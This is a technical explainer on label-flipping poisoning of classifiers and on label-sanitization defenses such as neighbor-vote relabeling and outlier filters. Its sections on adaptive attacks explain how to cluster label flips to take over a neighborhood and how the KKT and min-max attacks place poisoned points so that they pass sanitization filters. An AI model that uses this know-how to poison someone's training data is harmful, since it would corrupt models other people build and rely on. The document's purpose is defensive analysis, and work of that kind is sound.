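# Label sanitization and relabeling defenses against label-flipping poisoning

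## Label flipping, label cleaning and the attacker who knows the defense

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or emails, into classes. Each training example pairs an input with a label that gives its class. In a label-flipping attack, someone changes some of the labels but none of the inputs, and the victim trains on the result. This is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to damage or control the resulting model. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), Battista Biggio and colleagues first proposed label flipping as an attack on support vector machines, a classic type of classifier.

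Label sanitization is a defense against label flipping. The defender looks for suspect labels before or during training, then deletes those examples, corrects their labels, or ignores the labels. Most of the tools grew out of ordinary data cleaning, where wrong labels come from tired annotators and ambiguous images. It is much less clear how well they work against an attacker who knows the defense, or how many correct labels they discard.

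### The attack

Write the training set as n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. The attacker supplies a new list of labels y′ that differs from y in at most p places. Each changed label is a label flip, and p, or the share p/n, is the flip budget. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, put the attacker's best choice, for two classes, as an optimization problem with two levels:

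> choose y′, with p labels changed, to maximize L(θ(y′)), where θ(y′) = Train((x₁, y′₁), …, (xₙ, y′ₙ))

Train is the victim's learning procedure, θ(y′) is the model it yields, and L is that model's loss, a measure of its error, on separate examples. The attacker has too many options to try them all. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of flips, and each needs its own training run. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, such as flipping one label at a time and keeping whichever flip increases the loss most.

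The simplest attack flips labels at random instead of optimizing which ones to flip. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 images of handwritten digits. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Random errors pull a model in different directions, so much of their effect cancels out. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), an attacker may need to flip the labels on a large share of the data to ruin a model's overall accuracy.

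Optimized flips do more damage than random ones for the same budget. Cinà and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with showing that random flips can be far from the best choice and that finding the best choice is NP-hard. Nobody has an efficient exact method for NP-hard problems, so published attacks of this kind use approximations.

The attacker may also want the model to fail only on chosen inputs and behave normally elsewhere. Label flipping is very efficient for this purpose. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) flipped 48 labels, 0.5% of the training set, and made an acoustic classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about three points if the test set has the same mix. Although 48 labels is a small share of the dataset, it is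 equal to about a sixth of the number of trucks. Flipping 192 labels also made the classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, and overall accuracy was 86.4%, still statistically indistinguishable from the figure before the attack.

The usual measure here is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the trained model misclassifies as the attacker wants. These inputs can be a class, a subgroup, every image that carries a secret visual trigger, or a single input. For a single input, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how to compute the fewest label flips the attacker needs. In its setting, each training label adds a fixed amount to the input's class scores. The method calculates how far each possible flip would narrow the gap between the winning class and a rival, then adds up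 these effects from largest to smallest until the gap closes. Because the effects are additive, no smaller set of flips would be enough.

### Who can change labels

Label flipping is a practical threat because many organizations buy labels or collect them from strangers, so attackers may be able to reach them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders routinely collect data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web.

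The simplest way for an attacker to corrupt labels is to work as a paid annotator. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, a standard vision dataset. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, argue that a group of colluding workers could mislabel data unnoticed, because anyone can join such a pool and the labels are already noisy. They also describe an attack that needs no human annotators. In knowledge distillation, a new "student" model trains on the predictions of an existing "teacher" model, so whoever supplies the teacher supplies the labels. This attacker has more freedom than a crowd worker, who must pick one class, because a teacher can output any mixture of probabilities over the classes.

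Tags scraped from the web are a third source, and attackers have already exploited them. Cinà and colleagues cite a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. The group added mislabeled pictures rather than changing existing labels, but a model trained on those tags would learn the same wrong association.

### What a sanitizer consists of

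Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, divide a label audit into three independent choices: a space in which to compare examples, a score, and a rule that turns scores into deletions. This division fits most sanitizers if the rule can also lead to responses other than deletion.

The comparison needs either a model's predictions or a feature space, which is the numerical representation in which a defense compares examples. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The network's training data matters, because a network trained on the suspect labels has already learned some of the flips. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) distinguishes detectors that score an example with a model trained on it from detectors that split the data into parts and score each part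 with a model that was not trained on it. The second approach stops the model from memorizing the label under examination, but the model can still learn a pattern shared by flips elsewhere in the data.

The score then reduces the comparison to one number per example, such as the share of the example's twenty nearest neighbors that have a different label, or the model's loss on the assigned label. Confident learning, a widely used cleaning method, fits this scheme only loosely because it also estimates how often each pair of classes is confused across the whole dataset.

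Finally, the defender chooses how many examples to act on and what to do with them. They can select every example that scores above a threshold, a fixed number of top-scoring examples, or a fixed fraction of each class. The defender can then delete these examples (filtering), give them new labels (relabeling), or ignore their labels and train on the inputs with methods that learn from unlabeled data.

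Some defenders also have a trusted set, a small set of examples whose labels they know to be correct. It helps them choose thresholds and check the final model. Paudice and colleagues assume the defender has one, arguing that an organization can usually check a small part of its data by hand. Dey and Islam assume the defender has neither a trusted set nor any sign that an attack took place.

The correctly labeled examples that a sanitizer wrongly removes or relabels are mostly hard examples, which a model fits late or with high loss because they are rare, ambiguous or near the boundary between two classes. A photograph of a dog that looks like a cat has a high loss under the label "dog", and so does a photograph of an ordinary cat that an attacker has relabeled "dog".

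Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, measured how badly a high-loss rule confuses mislabeled examples with correct but difficult ones. They gave random labels to 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Then they kept only the quarter that scored as most difficult, a common way to pick informative examples. A model trained on that quarter reached 27.5% accuracy, against 81.8% for one trained on a random quarter. Keeping only the easiest examples avoids the wrong labels, but they found those subsets the least informative. Their remedy is to train several small models from different random starts. A mislabeled example tends to rank among the hardest for all of them, while a correct example near a boundary moves up and down the ranking from one model to the next.

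### Counting what a detector gets right

Precision is the share of flagged examples that were flipped, and recall is the share of flipped examples that the detector flagged. The two can differ widely when flips are rare.

Take 50,000 examples with 1,500 flips, a budget of 3%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the flips and wrongly flags 5% of the correct labels. It catches 1,350 flips. But there are 48,500 correct labels, and 5% of those is 2,425. The detector flags 3,775 examples in all, and only about 36% of them were flipped. What this costs depends on the action:

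| Response to the 3,775 flagged examples | Labeled examples left | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Delete them | 46,225 | 150 |
| Ignore the labels, keep the inputs | 46,225 (plus 3,775 unlabeled) | 150 |
| Have an expert check each one | 50,000 | 150 |
| Relabel all of them automatically | 50,000 | 2,575 |

The last row assumes that relabeling corrects every flipped label it flags and makes every correct label it flags wrong, which leaves the cleaned dataset with more wrong labels than the poisoned one. The new errors may still do less harm than the attacker's flips, because nobody chose them to do harm. Precision drops further with a smaller attack budget. At 250 flips and the same error rates, only about 8% of the flagged examples were flipped. The 2,425 correctly labeled examples that were flagged are also unlikely to be a random sample, because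 hard examples tend to score as suspicious.

Researchers often use two summaries to judge a score without fixing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked flipped example scores higher than a randomly picked correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detector above, treated as a yes-or-no score with ties counted as half, has an AUROC of 0.925, even though nearly two in three of its flags are wrong. AUPRC averages precision over the ranking as recall rises from zero to one. Guessing gives roughly the share of flips in the data, here 0.03. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which is where a defender who can delete only a limited number of examples acts.

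Pickler and colleagues use a different measure, the share of wrong labels that remain if the defender examines exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels. They assume that a specialist then relabels every flagged example correctly. This isolates detection quality, as they intended, but it also means that a false alarm wastes only the specialist's time. A defender who automatically deletes flagged examples would lose correctly labeled data with each false alarm.

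None of these numbers measures the model that the defender finally trains. Some flips contribute more to an attack than others, so a detector can catch 90% of them and miss the ones that matter. Deleting correctly labeled examples also affects accuracy, probably more so when the examples are hard. Measuring these effects requires retraining on the cleaned data and testing both accuracy on ordinary inputs and attack success rate. Dey and Islam did this and found cases where the detector with the higher AUROC left the more compromised model. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026), which presents a method for ordinary label noise, also reports separate results for noise removed, noise remaining, clean examples kept and the accuracy of the classifiers trained afterwards.

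### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the victim's system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and gray-box attackers fall in between. These categories can mislead when the subject is a defense. For example, Paudice and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the learning algorithm, the loss, the training data and the features, but who chooses which labels to flip without accounting for a sanitizer.

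Attackers should therefore be ranked separately by how much they know about the defense. The least informed attacker is unaware of any sanitizer and flips whichever labels do the most damage. A better-informed attacker knows the method, for example that the defender compares each label with its neighbors' labels, but has to guess the settings or rebuild the feature space from a similar network. The most informed attacker has the exact score and features, and can compute the score each candidate flip would get, discard those above the defender's likely threshold, and use the flip budget on the most harmful of the rest. An adaptive flipper is an attacker at either of the last two levels who chooses flips to get past the defense or exploit it.

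It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the method, since many cleaning tools and image encoders are public. Dey and Islam assumed the most knowledgeable attacker, one who has the defender's score, encoder and scoring code. But this attacker could choose only which examples to flip and did not redesign the whole attack around the defense, so they present the result as a lower bound on what an adaptive flipper can do. Their caution has a precedent in attacks that alter inputs after training, where NIST describes a history of defenses that passed tests against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. These include 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented with attacks tailored to each.

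### Accidental errors and chosen ones

Accidental label errors are mostly uncoordinated. One annotator misreads an image, another clicks the wrong button, and each wrong label usually ends up surrounded by correct ones that contradict it. The errors do follow patterns, because people confuse similar classes more often than dissimilar ones, but nobody selects the images so that the errors will reinforce each other.

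An attacker who knows the defense can choose label flips that it will miss. Suppose a sanitizer compares each label with those of the five nearest neighbors. A single flipped label in a uniform region disagrees with all five. But if the attacker flips six images that are one another's nearest neighbors to the same label, each flipped label agrees with its five neighbors, and the sanitizer passes all six. The sanitizer may also delete a correctly labeled image whose nearest neighbors belong to that group, because its label now disagrees with theirs.

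Most cleaning methods were built and tested for accidental label errors. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tests only symmetric noise, in which a fixed share of each class gets labels drawn evenly from the other classes. Pickler and colleagues' benchmark adds real human mistakes and noise that sends each class's errors to one particular other class, but it has no attacker. Horváth and colleagues allow the wrong labels to depend on the data in any way, but their claims hold only where wrong labels mostly have higher loss than correct ones, a condition that an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to break. NIST describes the same premise behind training-data sanitization in general, that poisoned examples typically differ from the rest. Paudice and colleagues built their defense specifically against label flipping, but left to future work attackers who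 limit their own detectability and coordinated flips that serve one objective.

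## Relabeling by nearest neighbors

Examples that lie close together usually belong to the same class, so a label that disagrees with the labels around it is suspect. This idea long predates research on poisoning. In *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, Wilson (1972) analyzed a procedure now called edited nearest neighbors. It deletes every training example whose label differs from the majority label of its three nearest neighbors, then gives each new input the label of the nearest remaining example. Wilson found that, even with few labeled examples, the error in many problems came close to the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier can reach.

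Wilson wanted to improve an ordinary classifier, but editing also removes scattered wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 examples lie in a region that belongs to one class, and someone flips 200 of their labels at random. Editing keeps a flipped label only if at least two of its three neighbors are also flipped, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, so about 21 flipped labels remain. Editing also deletes about 83 of the 800 correct labels, because they too can have two or more flipped neighbors. The share of wrong labels falls from 20% to just under 3%.

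Wilson's theory does not cover repeating the procedure to catch the remaining flips. Tomek (1976) pointed out that the proof assumes independently chosen examples. After one round of editing, the examples are no longer independent, since whether each one stays depends on its neighbors.

### The relabeling rule

Paudice and colleagues turned the neighbor vote into a defense against label flipping that changes suspect labels instead of deleting the examples. The defender picks a number of neighbors k and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1, then does the following for each training example i:

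1. Find the k training examples nearest to xᵢ, not counting example i itself.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbors and compute cᵢ, the share of the neighbors that have it.
3. If cᵢ ≥ η, give example i that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the pass until no label changes. With k = 10, an email labeled "legitimate" might have eight neighbors labeled "spam" and two labeled "legitimate". The share of spam neighbors is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 changes the email's label to "spam" and a threshold of 0.9 leaves it unchanged.

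With two classes and η = 0.5, as in the main experiment, the condition in step 3 always holds because two shares that add up to one cannot both be below a half. The rule therefore replaces every label with its neighbors' vote, and an example's original label counts only as a vote on other examples. (With an even k the vote can tie, and the published algorithm has no rule for ties.) In effect, a nearest-neighbor classifier relabels the whole training set, and the final model learns from those labels, including the classifier's mistakes.

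Some of those mistakes fall on correct labels in places where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expected a similar share of each class to change, so that the new errors would roughly balance. That is reasonable only if the two classes are about equally common there. Suppose the overlap is a random mix of 30% class A and 70% class B. With k = 10, about 85% of the A examples have at most four A neighbors, so the rule relabels them B, while only about 5% of the B examples become A. This may reduce overall accuracy only slightly, since B is the better guess throughout that region, but most of the class A examples there lose their correct labels.

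### The greedy attack and the tests

Paudice and colleagues tested the defense against a greedy attack, which adds one flip at a time. In each round, the attacker retrains the classifier once for every label not yet flipped, then keeps the most harmful flip. With 100 training examples and a budget of 20 flips, this takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs, which is quick for a linear classifier. The final set of flips may not be the most harmful one possible, because the attacker never reconsiders an earlier choice.

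The three datasets were BreastCancer (569 tumor records), Spambase (4,100 emails) and the ones and sevens from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits (13,007 images). The experiments used ten random splits of each dataset, with 100 examples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. The attack targeted a linear classifier. The defender chose k by its performance on the validation set, a trusted set that the attacker could not alter.

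When the labels were not cleaned, an attacker who flipped 20% of them raised the average test error by a factor of 2.8 on BreastCancer, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. With relabeling, the error was similar to that on clean data for BreastCancer and Spambase, and very slightly higher for MNIST. When there was no attack, relabeling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

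On BreastCancer, a larger k worked better against many flips, and a smaller k worked slightly better with few or none. The threshold mattered more than k. Raising it left more flipped labels uncorrected, while a low threshold slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

These are good results, but the test favored the defense. The trusted set was as large as the training set. A defender with 100 trusted labels could simply train on those, and Paudice and colleagues did not report how well that would have worked. A fairer test would have many more suspect labels than trusted ones.

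The more serious problem is that the attacker did not know about the relabeling. Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attack to flip points far from the boundary between the classes, where each flip does the most damage to a linear classifier. The neighbors of a flipped point there all have the correct label, so the attack put its flips where the defense works best.

### Taking over a neighborhood

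An adaptive attacker would place flips close together to influence the vote. With k = 10 and η = 0.5 again, twenty isolated flips achieve nothing, because the correct labels around each one outvote it.

Now suppose the attacker puts all 20 flips into one region of about 33 points, so that they make up 60% of it. If the flips are evenly mixed with the correct labels, every point in the region has about six flipped neighbors and four correct ones, so the wrong label wins each vote. The rule keeps all 20 flips and changes the region's 13 correct labels to the wrong class, leaving 33 wrong labels. If the defender deleted outvoted examples instead, the region would keep its 20 flips and lose its 13 correct examples, which is still harmful but less so than relabeling them.

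This calculation assumes an even mix and ignores the edges of the region. If the attacker scattered the flips through the region at random, some neighborhoods would keep a correct majority by luck, and only about 26 of the 33 points would get the wrong label (counting half of the ties as wrong). The edges matter more, because a point on the edge has about half its neighbors outside the region. Only about three of its ten neighbors are then flips, so the rule gives it the correct label. In a round patch of 33 points on a flat surface, only six or seven points are far enough inside to have all ten neighbors in the patch.

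The full effect needs a group of points that stands apart from the rest of the data, such as photographs of one unusual breed of dog. The ten nearest neighbors of each member are then other members, so points outside the group don't affect its labels. Repeating the pass does not help the defender, because the whole group agrees on the wrong label after the first pass. In the middle of a larger class, repeated passes should help, since they tend to shrink the mislabeled patch from its edges inward.

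A higher threshold stops the defense from adding wrong labels, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to keep flips from being corrected. The rule corrects a flip only if the correct label's share among the neighbors reaches η. The next table gives the largest region in which 20 flips can do each kind of damage, under the same assumptions and with k = 10.

| Threshold η | Largest region in which all 20 flips survive | Largest region in which the rule also makes correct labels wrong | Wrong labels the rule adds there |
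|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 points | 33 points | 13 |
| 0.6 | 40 points | 33 points | 13 |
| 0.8 | 67 points | 25 points | 5 |
| 0.9 | 100 points | 22 points | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the attacker hardly needs to concentrate the flips. Two flipped neighbors out of ten are enough to block a correction, and flipping 20% of the labels produces that many in an average neighborhood. This fits what Paudice and colleagues saw when they raised the threshold.

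The defender can also raise k. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) recommends setting k to more than twice the number of poisoned examples, so that they can never be a majority among any example's neighbors. The paper's defense deletes an example if its label is not the most common one among its k neighbors in a neural network's feature space. The attacks tested in the paper alter images slightly and leave the labels correct, so the results do not measure protection against label flips, although the same counting argument applies.

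With k = 5,000, the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class, the neighbor filter caught 799 of 800 poisoned images and deleted only 0.6% of the clean ones. A simple form of outlier removal, which deletes the images farthest from the center of their class, caught 395 of the 800. In a second test, with only 500 images plus the poison as suspect data, the neighbor filter caught nearly all the poison and deleted 4.3% of the clean images.

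Such a large k works only when the features separate the classes cleanly. In the test with k = 5,000, Peri and colleagues first trained the network on clean data alone, which a defender with suspect labels may not have. Under the rule, defending against 20 label flips takes k = 41, which is about two-fifths of a 100-example training set like those of Paudice and colleagues. A k this large would also relabel any isolated group with fewer than about 20 members, even without an attack, because the surrounding examples would outvote it.

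This problem is worse with more than two classes. Peri and colleagues note that even when k is above their limit, the attacker's label can be the most common if the other neighbors are divided among several classes. They did not see this happen, since neighborhoods in their feature space usually contained only two classes. An attacker who can choose where to flip labels could look for neighborhoods with more than two.

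### How much damage a flip budget can buy

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) builds an attack on this principle. The attack divides the data into clusters and gives each cluster the most common label among its members. The attacker then flips just over half the labels in a cluster, which changes the label of the whole cluster, and starts with the smallest clusters because they need the fewest flips. Against a range of ordinary classifiers, this raised test error at least as much as random flips or flips near the class boundary, and often much more.

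If the cluster centers stay fixed and both the attacker and the defender know them, the number of added errors on the training set is provably at most about twice the flip budget. The attacker must flip about half the labels in a cluster to change its majority label, and this can mislabel at most the whole cluster.

The same limit applies to relabeling in the simplest case. If every example is a neighbor of exactly ten others and each region belongs to one class, twenty flips produce 200 wrong votes. Each wrong label in the cleaned data needs at least six of them, so the attacker can cause at most 33. The takeover of a 33-point region reaches this maximum. For any k, the limit is under two wrong labels per flip if ties go to the correct label. In real data, some examples are neighbors of dozens of others, and an attacker who flips those first can cause more than two wrong labels per flip.

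Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, show how to find nearly the best flips against a nearest-neighbor classifier with two classes. Their goal is to choose at most m flips so that the neighbor vote is wrong on as many data points as possible. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Cut the data at random into small groups, in such a way that most points are in the same group as all of their k nearest neighbors.
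2. Within each group, try every possible set of flips and record the best result for each number of flips.
3. Decide how to divide the budget among the groups, building up the best total one group at a time.

Only points whose neighbors ended up in different groups cause any loss. On average, the number of wrong votes is at least the true maximum minus εn, where n is the number of points and ε is an accuracy setting the attacker chooses.

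This result matters for the defense of Paudice and colleagues, which at η = 0.5 gives each training point the label its neighbors vote for. The number of wrong labels left after cleaning is therefore the number of training points whose neighbors vote wrongly, ignoring whether a point votes on itself. An attack that is nearly optimal against the nearest-neighbor classifier is also nearly optimal at leaving wrong labels in the cleaned dataset. It may not do the most harm to the linear model trained on that dataset, because some wrong labels hurt the model more than others.

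This algorithm is too slow to run on realistic data. Its running time is n · 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), where d is the number of features, and even a single group of 33 points has more than eight billion possible sets of flips. But the algorithm does show that the problem breaks into small local pieces, because each vote depends on only k points. A real attacker could use the same structure with faster searches, as Tavallali and colleagues did with clusters.

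The local structure also lets the defender prove things. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, calculate how many poisoned training examples a neighbor vote can survive. Let s₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and s₂ the number for the runner-up. A flip can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap by two. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

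> ⌈(s₁ − s₂ + t)/2⌉ − 1

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the winner and 0 if it would go to the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding up. A vote of ten to nothing survives five poisoned examples in the first case and four in the second. The guarantee covers examples that an attacker adds, removes or alters, as well as label flips.

The defender can use the neighbors' votes in the poisoned data to compute a certificate for each cleaned label. If ten neighbors vote nine to one and the attacker flipped at most three labels in the dataset, the original labels would have produced the same result. If the attacker could flip 20 labels, the vote gives no guarantee, because all ten neighbors' labels could have been flipped.

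Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000. As expected, a smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack but made the guaranteed accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned training examples, a version that counts every training example within a fixed distance had a guaranteed accuracy 22.9% and 40.8% higher than two leading certified defenses. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised the guaranteed accuracy of nearest neighbors by 43%, assuming that nobody poisoned CLIP.

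The guarantee covers the vote, not a model trained on the relabeled data. A few wrong labels far from an input can change a linear classifier's prediction on it. A defender who wants the guarantee has to classify with the vote itself, which may reduce accuracy only slightly if the features are good. A certificate also shows only that the vote would have been the same without the attack. The vote can still be wrong, and often is for hard examples.

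### Flips near the class boundary

Paudice and colleagues designed their defense for flips far from the class boundary. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that these are the wrong flips to worry about. They study support vector machines, which classify an input x by a weighted vote of the training examples:

> f(x) = sign(Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ K(x, xⱼ) + b)

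Here yⱼ is +1 or −1, K measures the similarity of two inputs, b is a constant, and training sets each weight λⱼ between 0 and a limit C. Most examples usually get a weight of zero. The others, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Flipped examples far from the boundary have the highest loss, so they are easy to spot, and C already limits the damage they do. Flipping the labels of heavily weighted support vectors should do more harm.

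The two papers disagree partly because they study different classifiers. In a plain linear classifier, a misclassified example's influence grows with the size of its feature values, so a single distant example with a flipped label can shift the boundary far. The limit C prevents this when the similarity measure is also bounded, as it is in Bal and colleagues' experiments.

FLORAL flips some labels itself during training instead of trying to find the poisoned ones. In each round, it ranks the examples by weight, randomly picks some of those with the highest weights, flips their labels, and takes one training step on the altered labels. The model gradually learns a boundary that depends little on any small group of labels. FLORAL deletes no examples and changes labels only temporarily, so it avoids permanently relabeling hard examples. On a small synthetic dataset that already contained flipped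 labels, FLORAL's own flips reversed 25–35% of them.

Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with an undefended support vector machine and with the relabeling method of Paudice and colleagues. The table lists some of the final test accuracies, averaged over five runs. Moon is a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, and IMDB is a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative.

| Data and attack | Labels flipped | No defense | Relabeling | FLORAL |
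|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, no attack | 0% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon, greedy attack | 10% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Moon, greedy attack | 25% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| MNIST 1 or 7, no attack | 0% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| MNIST 1 or 7, support vectors | 10% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| MNIST 1 or 7, support vectors | 25% | 74.1% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| MNIST 1 or 7, alfa-tilt attack | 25% | 71.3% | 52.6% | 78.8% |
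| IMDB, influential reviews | 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

Relabeling did as well as FLORAL at 25% flips against the greedy attack, which Paudice and colleagues designed it to counter. Without an attack, it lost almost nine points on Moon, much more than Paudice and colleagues had found on their data. But with two other choices for the similarity measure and the limit C, it lost nothing on clean Moon data.

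The results for flipped support vectors only partly support the argument against neighbor votes near the boundary. On MNIST at 10%, relabeling kept accuracy at 97.7% while the undefended model fell to 92.0%, so the votes still helped. Ones and sevens look quite different, so even a support vector probably has neighbors mostly of its own class. The argument should be stronger for classes that overlap more. FLORAL also had an advantage in this test, because the attack chose its flips by the same rule that FLORAL uses in training.

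Bal and colleagues ran relabeling with thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, matched to the share of flipped labels, whereas Paudice and colleagues had used 0.5. They meant to show the method at its strongest, but the higher thresholds probably weakened it. In a region of one class with 25% of labels flipped at random, and with the 20 neighbors they used on Moon, the correct label reaches a threshold of 0.75 only about 62% of the time, but would exceed 0.5 about 99% of the time. Some of the poor results may therefore come from the choice of thresholds.

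The settings alone do not explain why relabeling was sometimes worse than no defense, since a higher threshold should mostly leave labels unchanged. On the film reviews, relabeling scored 15 points lower than no defense. On MNIST under alfa-tilt, an attack that flips labels to tilt the boundary, it fell to 52.6%, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. This pattern would appear if flipped labels outnumbered correct ones in whole neighborhoods. A quarter of all the labels is about half of one class, so if most of the flips fell on the same digit, they could form the majority across large areas of that class, and relabeling would then flip the remaining correct labels there.

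## Attacks designed around outlier filters

Most tests of relabeling used attacks designed without regard to the defense. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version 2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang instead picked five common outlier filters and designed attacks to get past all of them. They had attacked two of these filters a year earlier, but nobody had yet systematically tested sanitization against attackers who plan for it.

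The attacker adds training points equal to at most 3% of the clean data and chooses their features and labels, but cannot change existing points. The defender scores every point, discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender will use. An attack therefore counts as successful only if it raises the test error against every filter.

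### The five filters

| Filter | Score | Does a label flip change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Distance from the point to the average of its class | Yes |
| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages | Yes |
| Training loss | Loss on the point under a model trained on all the data | Yes |
| Singular-value decomposition | Size of the part of the point that lies outside the data's main directions of variation | No |
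| Nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | No |

The last column matters for label flipping. A flip leaves the input where it was, so the last two filters can remove a flipped example only if its input was already unusual. (This neighbor filter measures distance and ignores labels, unlike the neighbor vote used for relabeling.)

The centroid and slab filters work better against flips when the classes are far apart. An example at the center of its class has a slab score of zero, and after a flip its score reflects the whole distance between the two centers. This makes the flip easy to spot for handwritten ones and sevens, but hard to spot for film reviews, where the centers are close together compared with the spread of each class.

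### How the attacks get past them

Koh and colleagues' first idea was to put the added points close together. This helps against the nearest-neighbor filter because six copies of a point each have five neighbors at distance zero, however far they are from the rest of the data. It helps against the singular-value filter because a large enough group can create one of the main directions of variation. It also helps against the loss filter because fitting a group reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one stray point.

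Concentrating the points does not weaken the attack on this type of classifier. The support vector machine minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θᵀx), where y is +1 or −1 and θ contains the model parameters. A point with positive loss pushes θ in the direction yx, so two such points with the same label have the same effect as two copies of the point halfway between them. The attacker can therefore replace all the added points of one class with copies of their average. If the region a filter allows is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points, the average is allowed too. Koh and colleagues proved that any model an attacker can produce with many different points can also be produced with only two distinct points, one per class, as long as the allowed region stays fixed. The same holds for logistic regression. Deleting duplicates would not help the defender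 much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

The centroid and slab filters are harder to fool this way, since 3% of the data cannot move a class average very far. But this stability also makes them predictable. The attacker can work out the allowed region F from the clean data and search inside it:

> choose added points P, all within F, to maximize L(θ(P)), where θ(P) = Train(clean data + P)

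This is the same two-level problem that a label flipper faces, except that the attacker now chooses positions. It is too hard to solve exactly, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations.

The influence attack starts with randomly chosen training examples and flips their labels. It estimates how a small change in each point's features would affect the test loss, moves the points in the harmful direction, and returns any point that leaves the allowed set F to the nearest position inside it. The improved version moves only two points and adds many copies of each.

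The KKT attack starts by choosing the model that the defender should end up with. Koh and colleagues call its parameters decoy parameters. They need a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not make training settle on them. To find candidates, the attacker adds flipped copies of test examples to the clean data and trains on the result. The attacker then looks for allowed points that satisfy

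> gradient of the clean data's loss at θ_decoy + gradient of the added points' loss at θ_decoy = 0

The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker condition for a minimum, which has a further term if the defender uses regularization, a penalty on large parameters. If the condition holds, a defender who trains on the combined data learns the decoy parameters. The attack can work without reaching them exactly, and aiming for an unattainable decoy sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

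The min-max attack repeatedly adds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, then updates the model. The original version tends to choose points that the final model never fits, so the loss filter removes them. Koh and colleagues fixed this by allowing only points with a low loss under the decoy parameters. These points have a high loss at first, but the loss falls as the model moves toward the decoy.

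### Results, including plain label flips

The table shows the test error with 3% added data. For the three new attacks, it shows the lowest error across the five filters. Enron is a set of emails labeled spam or legitimate, and IMDB is the set of film reviews.

| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Label flips (alfa), centroid filter only | about 5% | not tested | never reached |
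| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Image data was harder to attack. The influence attack raised the error from about 1% to 8% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, and had no appreciable effect on MNIST images of handwritten ones and sevens.

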